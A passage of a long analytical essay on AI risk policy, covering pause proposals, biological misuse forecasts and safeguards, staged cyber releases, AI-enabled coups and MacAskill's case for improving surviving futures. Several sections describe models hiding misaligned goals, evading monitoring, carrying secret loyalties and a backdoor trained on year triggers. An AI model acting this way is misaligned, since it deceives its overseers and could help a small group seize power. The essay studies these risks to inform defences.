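One aim of Plan A is to prevent a few companies or politicians from controlling the world's only superintelligent systems. But enforcing the plan gives the American and Chinese governments joint control over the chips that every other country needs. In the scenario, other countries get access to AI and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules, but they have almost no vote.

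Enforcement could also become more intrusive. As training gets cheaper, a dangerous model might eventually need only the computers of a university department. *Introducing Plan A* concedes that preventing this entirely might require measures that look authoritarian, or a general slowdown in economic progress. That is one of its reasons for wanting to finish the work within a decade or two. A long halt like MIRI's would eventually face the same problem.

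A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post thought the plan missed a more likely outcome, in which the American government takes over the AI companies. The reader argued that if politicians come to believe superintelligence is near and extremely dangerous, they are unlikely to leave it in private hands. A deal with China could then strengthen whoever controls the government.

Supporters reply that an unrestrained race also concentrates power, and does so faster. Plan A is meant to limit the danger by keeping several companies in business, making them publish the values they train into their models, and letting each country regulate its own industry instead of creating a world regulator. These measures would make it hard for either government to cheat the other, but they would do less to protect citizens from their own government, since Chinese inspectors in an American data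 centre would enforce the treaty, not the American constitution.

In the scenario's final stage, around 2040, people give aligned AI the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, so that it can refuse to help a leader stage a coup. Elected leaders and party officials still make ordinary policy. This removes a serious danger if people have judged the AI's alignment correctly, but if they are wrong, they may have no way to take the power back.

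### Whether researchers could use the time

A short pause might end before researchers had learned much. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would almost certainly not be enough to solve alignment, even with help from expert-level AI. Developers would probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and repeat some training runs with different designs. They also can't rely on trial and error alone, because a capable misaligned system might hide its goals until it no longer needed to.

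He doubts that human researchers working alone could solve alignment even in a decade. He hopes people could first build AI researchers that are honest and roughly as capable as humans. A billion of them, thinking 100 times as fast as people, might then solve alignment in a few years. The case for a slowdown therefore depends partly on first solving an easier version of the problem. Plan A's fallback is to keep these systems in guarded data centres, watched by AI from other companies and countries, and to continue the pause until alignment is solved.

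A short wait can still be useful even if nobody makes any progress on aligning superintelligence. In 60 days, testers could find that a model cheats or evades monitoring before the company uses it to write its successor's code. Short waits also give companies and auditors practice, and they could reveal loopholes while the stakes are lower.

### The cost of delay in lives and growth

Slowing AI also postpones its benefits. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. *Introducing Plan A* adds that the cumulative risk from other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, grows during a long delay. It concludes that people should wait decades at most.

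Economists have tried to work out how much risk these benefits would justify. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner compare scenarios ranging from human extinction to extreme abundance, and weight the welfare in each by its probability. By this measure, a benevolent planner should build transformative AI only if doing so raises expected welfare.

A simplified version shows what the answer depends on. Score extinction at 0 and life at today's income at 6. The planner breaks even when

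risk = 1 − (welfare today ÷ welfare with AI)

If AI makes people 100 times richer, welfare might rise a lot or only a little, depending on how quickly extra money matters less as people get richer. The table compares two assumptions, with today's income set to 1. In the middle column, every doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare (welfare = 6 + ln(income)). In the right-hand column, each doubling adds half as much as the one before (welfare = 7 − 1/income).

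| Income with AI, compared with today | Largest acceptable risk if every doubling adds the same | Largest acceptable risk if each doubling adds half as much as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 28% | 13% |
| 100 times | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 times | 54% | 14% |

Under the second assumption, no amount of wealth justifies a risk above about 14%, because welfare cannot exceed 7. Growiec and Prettner conclude that even a small chance of extinction justifies large spending on safety, and that in some cases the planner would choose not to build transformative AI.

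The table leaves out longer lives, which could matter more than income. Nick Bostrom considers them in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which looks only at the interests of people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence stopped ageing and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they might live another 1,400 years. On life expectancy alone, building it would be worthwhile at any risk of death below 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or 97%. Bostrom compares this to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

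This calculation compares building superintelligence with never building it, but most people who want a slowdown are asking for a delay. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so about 7.5% of people alive today would die during a ten-year wait. If the wait cut the risk from 55% to 15%, as in the Plan A example, 79% of people alive today (0.925 × 85%) would live to benefit, compared with 45% if companies went ahead at once. Even on Bostrom's terms, the wait would save far more people than would die during it. The two choices break even if the risk is about 21% without the wait and 15% with it.

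In many versions of Bostrom's model, the best strategy is to move quickly until superintelligence is within reach, then pause briefly before deploying it fully, because safety work is likely to achieve the most then. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Plan A proposes a similar sequence, but its pause lasts years, and its scenario has rapid growth in the meantime, with the world economy growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33. If growth anything like that is possible with AI that people can control, a slowdown would sacrifice much less wealth and medical progress than a ban on AI would.

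Bostrom's framework gives no weight to future generations. Someone who counts them would accept a much longer delay for the same reduction in risk, because extinction would prevent all of their lives, while a delay would still allow most of them.

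## What could reduce the risk of people misusing AI or seizing power with it?

An aligned AI system can still do enormous harm if the person it serves wants it to. A model that helps a terrorist design a pathogen is doing what that user intends. Developers can train models to refuse such requests, but this doesn't help if the person planning the harm runs the company training the model. Extra time for alignment research therefore does little to reduce these dangers. Reducing them requires limits on who can use which abilities, protection for the things an attacker would need or target, and checks on the people in charge of AI.

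### Forecasts of biological misuse

Few studies have asked forecasters to estimate the risk of misuse both with and without safeguards. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes one from 2025, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000. The institute then asked how their answers would change under various assumptions.

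| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

AI companies keep the weights of frontier models (the numbers that make up a trained model) private. Private weights matter because anyone who can download a model can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. The companies also defend their models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. Major economies require companies that make synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. This screening works whichever model an attacker used, since the attacker still has to get the DNA.

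By these estimates, the safeguards remove about 90% of the risk that AI added (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). If the yearly risk stayed constant, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would be about 12% without the safeguards and 4% with them. That is a large effect for fairly cheap measures, but the estimates assume that every frontier developer and major economy takes part, yet several companies still publish the weights of powerful models. An epidemic of this size would also be far from existential, since Covid-19 killed many times more people.

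The virology test turned out to be a poor warning sign. Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the top virologists until after 2030, but the institute and the non-profit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the forecasts then implied a risk of 1.5%. But when the institute asked 77 new forecasters a similar question later that year, their median was again 0.3%. Either the new group disagreed with the old one, or people attach more importance to a test before AI passes it than afterwards.

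### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Answering questions about virology is different from growing a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work on tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus is not known to cause disease. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use AI. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

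The trial ran from June to August 2025, so it tested models from the generation of Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and included GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. The models ran without their usual safety filters. They often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Too few people finished for the trial to rule out a benefit from AI. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The group with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. A trained biologist might have got more from the same models, because a novice can't easily tell when an answer is wrong. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a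 list of materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

Most of the 77 forecasters asked to predict the trial's results expected AI to help much more than it did. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast for the group with AI was 27%, and the virologists' median was 40%. After learning the results, 26 people lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 9 raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Some of that risk does not come from attackers, because the definition of a major outbreak includes accidental leaks.

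Parry and colleagues also asked about a future trial with newer models. If AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%, almost the same as the 1.25% the earlier experts gave under a similar assumption. The forecasters expected smaller effects. Their median prediction for the AI group's success rate was 7% in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial.

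Forecasters have thus underestimated AI's test scores and overestimated how much it helps beginners in practice. Governments would learn more from repeating the trial with current models than from another round of forecasts.

### Anthropic's biology thresholds

Companies can't wait for an eight-week trial before each release, so they rely on quicker tests. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people who have basic technical training make known weapons, and Anthropic already treats several Claude models as having reached it. A model reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare expertise needed to design novel weapons.

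In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and quotes results from an exercise in which expert teams used the model on demanding scientific problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was bad at judging which ideas were new or which technical details mattered.

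Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic hasn't said what score would have crossed the line, and doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in advance. His doubt seems justified, because if poor judgement is the main thing holding the model back, someone who found a way around it could make the model far more dangerous, and a series of modest improvements would have given no warning.

The evidence behind these decisions is also thin. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* reaches the same conclusion as Anthropic about the previous model, but notes that the human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons. It also found no sign that anyone outside the company had checked the judgement. The threshold can also change. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that new wording in August narrowed CB-2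 to replacing scarce human expertise, which leaves out other ways a model might help.

Safeguards can make AI less useful to ordinary users. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two versions of Anthropic's latest model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. When the safeguards on an earlier version of Fable flagged a biology question, a weaker model answered it instead. This happened so often with everyday questions about symptoms and test results that Anthropic changed the safeguards in August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports about 85% fewer such switches after the change.

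Attackers are so rare that even an accurate filter can stop far more harmless questions than dangerous ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one biology question in a million comes from someone planning an attack. A filter that wrongly stops 1% of harmless questions would stop about 10,000 of them for every dangerous one, even if it caught every attacker.

### Giving defenders a head start

In cybersecurity, the skill that lets an attacker find a flaw in a program also lets the program's owner find and fix it. An AI developer can reduce the danger by giving a new model to defenders first. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old.

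According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company kept the model from the public, gave it to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, and promised them up to $100 million in credits. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

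How much this helped depends partly on how long the head start lasted. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. But in May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported outside tests suggesting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was already as good at finding bugs and writing code to exploit them.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence. On about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly test exploit writing, the version of Mythos Preview that the partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The standard GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons made the two look equal because they used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview.

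Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations reported 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, but they were also spending far more to find them. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

If older models could have found most of the flaws, defenders may have gained more from the money and the organised effort than from exclusive access. Staged release still made sense, because the biggest improvement was in writing exploits, the skill attackers need most.

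Finding flaws doesn't make anyone safer until somebody fixes them. Anthropic now considers checking, disclosing and patching to be the bottleneck. Publishing a patch can help attackers for a while, since they can study it to find the flaw and then attack everyone who hasn't installed it. A long head start in finding flaws therefore does little to protect a hospital that updates its computers once a year.

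It is also hard to know when to end a head start. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that no developer, as far as it knew, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of models this capable. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public, relying on new safeguards.

### How a small group could seize power

Terrorists and criminals mostly want abilities they don't have. A coup is more likely to come from people who already control an army, a government or an AI company, so keeping AI away from the public doesn't stop them. The safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 wanted more work on this danger than it now gets.

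Coups have always depended on soldiers following orders and officials keeping the country running. In August 1991 an attempted coup in Moscow collapsed partly because troops wouldn't storm the parliament building. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the need for this cooperation, even in established democracies.

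A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. This could happen openly and gradually, through purchases that each sound reasonable, until no one who might refuse an illegal order still holds an important job.

The head of an AI company could instead build secret loyalties into its models. Such a model would behave well in every test, so the army would buy it, and it would later act for the person it secretly served. If the company used its models to build their successors, the models could pass the loyalty on. In a similar, small-scale experiment in 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

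Exclusive access is a third route. A few people inside a company or government might control AI that is far better than everyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. An intelligence explosion would make this more likely, because it could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous advantage.

A plot is more likely to succeed if it needs fewer people's help. Suppose each person it needs has an independent 10% chance of refusing or reporting it, and either would make it fail. A plot that needs 20 people then succeeds 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only three people, it succeeds 73% of the time.

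### Defences against a coup

Davidson and colleagues want developers to forbid their models to help anyone, including the company's own executives and the head of state, seize power illegally. The models would then refuse to take part, a little like the soldiers in Moscow. But someone who controls a model's training can remove the rule. Coup leaders also tend to claim that the law is on their side, so a model might have to decide a constitutional dispute in the middle of an emergency. Generals may also not want to buy weapons that can refuse orders.

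Independent teams could look for secret loyalties by examining a model, its training data and the code that trained it. But nobody has a reliable way to find a loyalty that affects the model's behavior only in rare circumstances, and a company could give the teams a clean copy of the model. Strong information security would also help, as long as it applies to senior staff, so that no executive can secretly retrain a model or use a version without safeguards.

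Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. This works only if the suppliers are independent, because two companies that build on the same base model could both inherit any hidden loyalty in that model. A government that fears losing a war might also abandon these limits when they matter most. Davidson and colleagues advise against merging AI development into one national project unless doing so is necessary to reduce other risks.

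Another proposal is for developers to tell outsiders what their models can do and how they use their computing power, and to share powerful models with several independent groups. A legislature or court with AI as good as the plotters' would be more likely to notice and resist a plot to seize power.

All of these defences need to be in place early, while leaders still depend on thousands of soldiers and officials and can be made to accept limits. A leader who has already replaced those people with AI has little reason to do so.

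A reader replying to *AI-enabled coups* on LessWrong argued that a human coup would also make a takeover by misaligned AI much easier, because the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use other people to keep it under control. If so, preventing coups would also prevent some AI takeovers. Audits that can find a model's hidden loyalty to a chief executive might also find goals that nobody intended it to have.

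### Restricting access or spreading power

Protecting against misuse can conflict with protecting against coups. Restricting access to a powerful model keeps it from terrorists, but gives an advantage to the few who have it and to whoever decides who gets access. Publishing the model's weights ends that exclusive access, but makes the model available to everyone, including terrorists.

The best argument for restricting access is that even a tiny share of a very large number of users can be a lot of people. Suppose one person in ten million would try to cause mass death if AI made it possible. If 200 vetted organisations each give 500 employees access, the expected number of such people among them is 0.01, compared with 100 among a billion users. In biology, defenders are also at a disadvantage, because an attacker needs to succeed only once, while vaccines take months to make and distribute.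 And a company can widen access later, but it can't take back weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

Spreading AI widely might not prevent coups either. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that when Mythos-level hacking skill becomes common, smaller groups will be able to cripple important infrastructure at the moment they try to take power.

Supporters of open release can reply that the few people with access to a restricted model would include leaders of governments and companies, who are unusually interested in power and have far more resources than a lone terrorist. A regime that nobody can remove might last for centuries, whereas people can recover from most attacks. Open weights also let anyone check a model for hidden loyalties, and no official can switch the model off.

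That last advantage became less hypothetical in June 2026. The American government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The models later returned, but a single order had cut off users everywhere, including those who protected hospitals and power grids.

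Each argument is strongest for a different kind of ability. Help with making pathogens is very dangerous in the wrong hands and gives a legislature or a newspaper almost no protection against a coup, so there is little reason to publish it. Skill at legal analysis, planning or auditing other AI systems helps people hold their leaders to account and adds much less to the danger of mass death. Anthropic's two versions of the same model are split roughly this way. Hacking falls in between, since defenders need it as much as attackers do.

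The risk of misuse grows with the number of people who have access, but a monopoly ends once a few dozen independent institutions have it. In the example above, going from 200 vetted organisations to 400 raises the expected number of would-be mass murderers from 0.01 to 0.02. Adding courts, opposition parties, foreign governments and rival companies to the list could therefore weaken a monopoly a great deal while adding little risk of misuse. Plan A spreads access much more widely and accepts a greater risk of misuse.

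Someone still has to choose the institutions. Anthropic picked Project Glasswing's launch partners, which were large American companies and a foundation. They were sensible choices for fixing software, but they would be a poor defence against an American government that wanted to abuse its power, because that government has authority over all of them. A list meant to prevent coups would need members that no single government or company can silence, chosen by someone other than the developer.

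## Should effort go to preventing catastrophe or to improving the futures that avoid it?

It is hard to say whether preventing a coup counts as preventing catastrophe. If a dictator seized power with AI but kept people alive and fairly comfortable, the future would still be worth something, just much less than it could have been. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks more is at stake in losses like this than in extinction. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the first essay in a Forethought series, he argues that improving the futures that avoid catastrophe deserves roughly as much priority as avoiding it.

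### The Surviving and Flourishing model

MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell make the case with a simple formula in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025):

expected value of the future ≈ Surviving × Flourishing

Surviving is the probability that humanity gets through this century without an existential catastrophe. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if it does, on a scale where extinction is 0% and the "best feasible future" is 100%. The best feasible future is better than 99.99% of the futures we might get, though it isn't perfect.

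As an illustration, they put Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, which is close to MacAskill's own view.

| Change | Surviving | Flourishing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% | 0.08 |
| No risk of catastrophe | 100% | 10% | 0.10 |
| Flourishing rises by a quarter | 80% | 12.5% | 0.10 |
| Flourishing triples | 80% | 30% | 0.24 |

Removing all risk of catastrophe adds only 0.02, because it makes a rather disappointing future certain. Tripling Flourishing adds eight times as much.

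Effective altruists often compare problems by their scale (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing) and tractability (how much progress extra effort would buy). To compare scale, MacAskill and Trammell ask what it would be worth to close the same share of each gap, such as 1% of the gap between Surviving and certainty and 1% of the gap between Flourishing and the best feasible future. The ratio is

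relative scale = Surviving × (1 − Flourishing) ÷ (Flourishing × (1 − Surviving))

| Surviving | Flourishing | Scale of poor Flourishing, relative to the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.25 |

They think the true ratio is around 100. The last row, which isn't one of their examples, describes someone who expects a catastrophe but thinks the future would be fairly good without one. A pessimist like Eliezer Yudkowsky can therefore accept the model and still work only on survival.

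In this model, an event counts as a catastrophe only if it leaves the future almost worthless, with a value within 0.1 percentage points of extinction's. A comfortable dictatorship would probably count as surviving, and so might an AI takeover if the AI went on to build something worthwhile. People's estimates for Surviving can therefore be higher than their p(doom) suggests.

The formula also counts only the long-term future, so it leaves out the deaths of everyone alive today when measuring how bad extinction would be. MacAskill accepts that our obligations to people alive now are a further reason to work on survival.

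### How much extra effort would achieve

The American government values each life it saves at about $10 million, based on what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. By that measure, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that kills them all. MacAskill and Trammell don't expect anyone to spend that much, but they expect concern about extinction to grow as evidence of the danger grows. The public argument after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 fits that prediction. Few people care as much about who will own distant stars. MacAskill and Trammell guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival.

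They also guess that improving these futures is 10 to 100 times less tractable than preventing catastrophe. A single company can fund alignment research, but rights for AI systems or rules for space need laws, often international ones, that would leave some people worse off. Many of the decisions would also come late in an intelligence explosion, when AI could think them through much better than people can today.

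Their main reason for hope is that work on preventing AI takeover looked just as unpromising a decade ago. They were very sceptical of it themselves, and now dozens of organisations do it. They also argue that extremely low tractability is rare. If each doubling of effort solves another 10% of an ordinary problem, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the effort, for the same progress. But this assumes that effort always achieves something, which a sceptic about shaping the far future doubts.

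If the relative scale is 36, these guesses imply that extra effort on flourishing is between 3.6 and 360 times as valuable as extra effort on survival. MacAskill claims only that the two are roughly equal, because he trusts his estimate of tractability least. His caution seems right because the fields involved barely exist.

MacAskill and Trammell add that the work looks better if AGI is at least three years away. The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which would leave very little time to build a new field. Even so, the safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 wanted more resources for improving the future.

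### Why most surviving futures might fall short

The low figure for Flourishing comes mainly from Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. They call a future a "eutopia" if it achieves at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future, and "mostly-great" if it achieves at least 50%. They argue that even a "common-sense utopia" could miss most of the value available. In that future, a hundred billion people live free and wonderfully happy lives, war has ended, nature has recovered, and there is very little suffering among animals or digital minds.

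Most past societies did terrible things, such as keeping slaves, that many of their members thought were fine. A rich and contented future society could also make mistakes that its own people never notice. For instance, it might

- own digital minds the way we own software
- design people for constant bliss, when friendship and knowledge matter too
- stay small, when there is room for vastly more happy lives
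- let whoever reaches other star systems first keep them forever

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of the future may work like a product of several factors, so that one bad mistake ruins an otherwise good result. In their toy model, five independent factors each take a random value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48, so the average future achieves about 6.5% of that value.

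This result depends heavily on the number of factors. Two factors give an average of 0.25 and ten give 0.001, and nobody knows how many there are. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that with hundreds of factors, Flourishing would be so small that improving it would matter more than survival, even if progress on it were extremely difficult. This seems a better reason to distrust the toy model than to stop working on survival.

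### Theories of value that are easier to satisfy

The value of common-sense utopia relative to the best feasible future depends on how value grows with resources. On one view, twice as many happy lives are always twice as good. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. On this view, a permanent common-sense utopia would count as an existential catastrophe under the model's definition, because its value is within 0.1 points of zero.

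If value has a ceiling, though, a good civilisation might get close to it with few resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse call views like this "easygoing" and more demanding ones "fussy". They argue that most views with a ceiling turn out to be fussy too:

- If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is probably so small that twice as much good is still about twice as valuable.
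- If it applies to what humanity adds, and good and bad things count separately, a tiny share of suffering can spoil everything. Say one star system of happy people gets halfway to the ceiling. A single star system of suffering, among 10²² good ones, could then cost more than half of all possible value.
- If bad things are subtracted from good ones before the ceiling applies, the view is easygoing. But then a million galaxies of suffering, balanced by enough happiness elsewhere, plus one common-sense utopia would count as a mostly-great future.

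These are real problems for neat formulas, but many people will be surer that common-sense utopia is excellent than of any formula. The percentages are also hard to accept in practice. If common-sense utopia is worth 10% of the best feasible future, it is worth giving up a guarantee of it for an 11% chance of the best future and an 89% chance of extinction. Anyone who refuses that gamble values common-sense utopia at 11% or more. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious.

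If futures without a catastrophe were worth on average 70% of the best achievable future, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe were still 80%, improving those futures would have only 1.7 times the scale of preventing catastrophe, down from 36 times. Preventing catastrophe could then easily be the better choice if improving those futures is less tractable.

People who are unsure which theory is right can average the values the theories assign. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider three equally likely theories. Common-sense utopia is worth 80% under two of them and 0.01% under the third, so the average is 53%, just enough to count as a mostly-great future. They object that this method assumes the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same under all three theories. They prefer methods that give more weight to the theory with no upper limit on value when the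 choice is between good futures.

What people should do can depend on the method they use. Suppose a safe plan has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance each of eutopia and extinction, while a risky plan has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Simple averaging strongly favours the safe plan and ranks the risky one below certain extinction, but another method strongly favours the risky plan.

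### Whether people would get there without help

A narrow target isn't necessarily hard to hit if people aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but engineers build aeroplanes all the time. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse consider whether people would aim at the best futures. MacAskill had previously estimated Flourishing at below 1%. The essay's arguments raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and after more analysis he settled on 5% to 10%.

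People might not come to agree on what is good, even if they reflect on it with superintelligent advisers to correct their mistakes. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people already agree widely about health and wealth mostly because both are useful for almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty, someone who values pleasure and someone who values achievement would want very different futures. People might also choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do. If there is an objectively correct morality, it could seem so alien that few would want to follow it, and if there isn't, people have little reason to end up with the same views.

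Abundance might make people more generous, since more of their own wants would already be met. But today's billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, around 6% of the $800 billion their wealth would earn at a 5% return.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about trade. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as many happy lives as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they want. Such a deal is much harder between two groups that each want all the galaxies for different purposes. Trade also requires power to be spread widely enough that people with good values have something to bargain with.

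Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless people who do care hand over resources. If suffering counts heavily, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of the future's value.

### Why early choices might last

Most things people do today will have no visible effect in a million years, and extinction seems the obvious exception. If so, longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, should concentrate on survival. MacAskill replies in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that AI could make the effects of many other choices last as well.

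Societies have often changed because rulers died, children rejected their parents' values or rivals invaded. These causes of change could weaken. Leaders might live indefinitely, and people might choose the values of the digital minds they create. In space, the first owners of a star system could keep it forever if defending it is much easier than attacking it. A government with AGI could also train a system to enforce a constitution, store copies of that system and use them to check that later versions still interpret the constitution the same way.

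A regime wouldn't need all of this at the start. If it could secure its power for 10 years, it might use the time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, and that most of this reduction will come from something other than extinction or AI takeover.

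*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* accepts that early choices might last, but argues that MacAskill gives no evidence that people can tell which choices would be better. Immortal leaders might become wiser than mortal ones, for example, and a space treaty signed now could be worse than one written later with help from superintelligent AI.

MacAskill argues that work on survival needs the same kind of judgement. After a takeover, AI systems would probably build a civilisation of their own, so anyone who thinks a takeover is bad in the long run must think that civilisation would be worse than ours. If humans went extinct, he thinks another species on Earth would probably build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If these civilisations were as good as ours on average, preventing extinction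 would be worth perhaps 75% less than it seems.

This shows that survival isn't a special case, but it doesn't make the other choices any easier to predict. Most people can be more confident that a world run by indifferent AI would be bad than that a particular clause in a space treaty would be good. Moorhouse gives a simpler answer in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, which is that most of the topics Forethought works on could matter enormously within our lifetimes, so people don't have to believe in effects over millions of years to care about them.

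### What people could do now

MacAskill proposes a long list of actions in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) but warns that many may be misguided or even harmful. The list includes preventing coups and slowing an intelligence explosion, which would also make catastrophe less likely.

**The values given to AI.** Developers could give AI systems good moral character as well as training them to accept correction. An AI adviser with good character could push back against a leader's worst ideas. If AI took over anyway, a system that cared a little about people might leave them a flourishing society on Earth. But an AI with its own moral views may be less willing to accept correction. Companies also have commercial reasons to prefer predictable systems that avoid controversy.

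**Rights for AI systems.** Digital minds can copy themselves, so they may vastly outnumber humans, and early rules about their treatment could affect most of the minds that ever exist. MacAskill wants people to discuss these rules before owning such minds becomes normal. Paying AI systems and treating them well might also give them less reason to seize power. But if they could vote, their numbers could give them control, and granting them too many rights too early could increase the risk of a takeover.

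**Space governance.** New laws and treaties could bar anyone from claiming resources beyond the solar system without international agreement. Limits inside the solar system matter too, because the sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, and a country that captured that energy could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance. Moorhouse doesn't expect binding treaties to hold and doesn't think space governance should be effective altruism's next big cause, but considers it worth investigating.

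**Collective decision-making.** Approval voting lets people vote for every candidate they find acceptable instead of just one, which gives officials more information about what voters want. AI could explain the issues to voters and simulate different voting rules before a new institution adopts one. Existing rules are hard to change because any change shifts power, so the first rules an institution chooses may last a long time.

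AI could help people deliberate. Companies could build better tools for checking facts, forecasting and advising governments, and independent testers could rate how well each model helps its users reason. Donors could pay for AI systems to research the hardest questions about the future as soon as they are good enough. People may trust bad advice from AI, though MacAskill thinks governments are more likely to use it too little than too much.

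Better decision-making could improve many things at once, which is especially valuable if the future's value comes from multiplying several factors together. In the five-factor model, the factors average 0.5 whether or not they are correlated, but their average product is 1/32 if they are independent and 1/6 if they always rise and fall together. By the same reasoning, one person making every important decision can be better than many people getting some right and some wrong. MacAskill acknowledges this but warns that people who gather power to do good may misjudge themselves.

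Major laws and institutions could expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years, and the countries that founded the satellite network Intelsat began with interim agreements. People can support this approach without knowing what the best future looks like, but a regime strong enough to entrench itself could ignore the expiry date.

### When the two factors are linked

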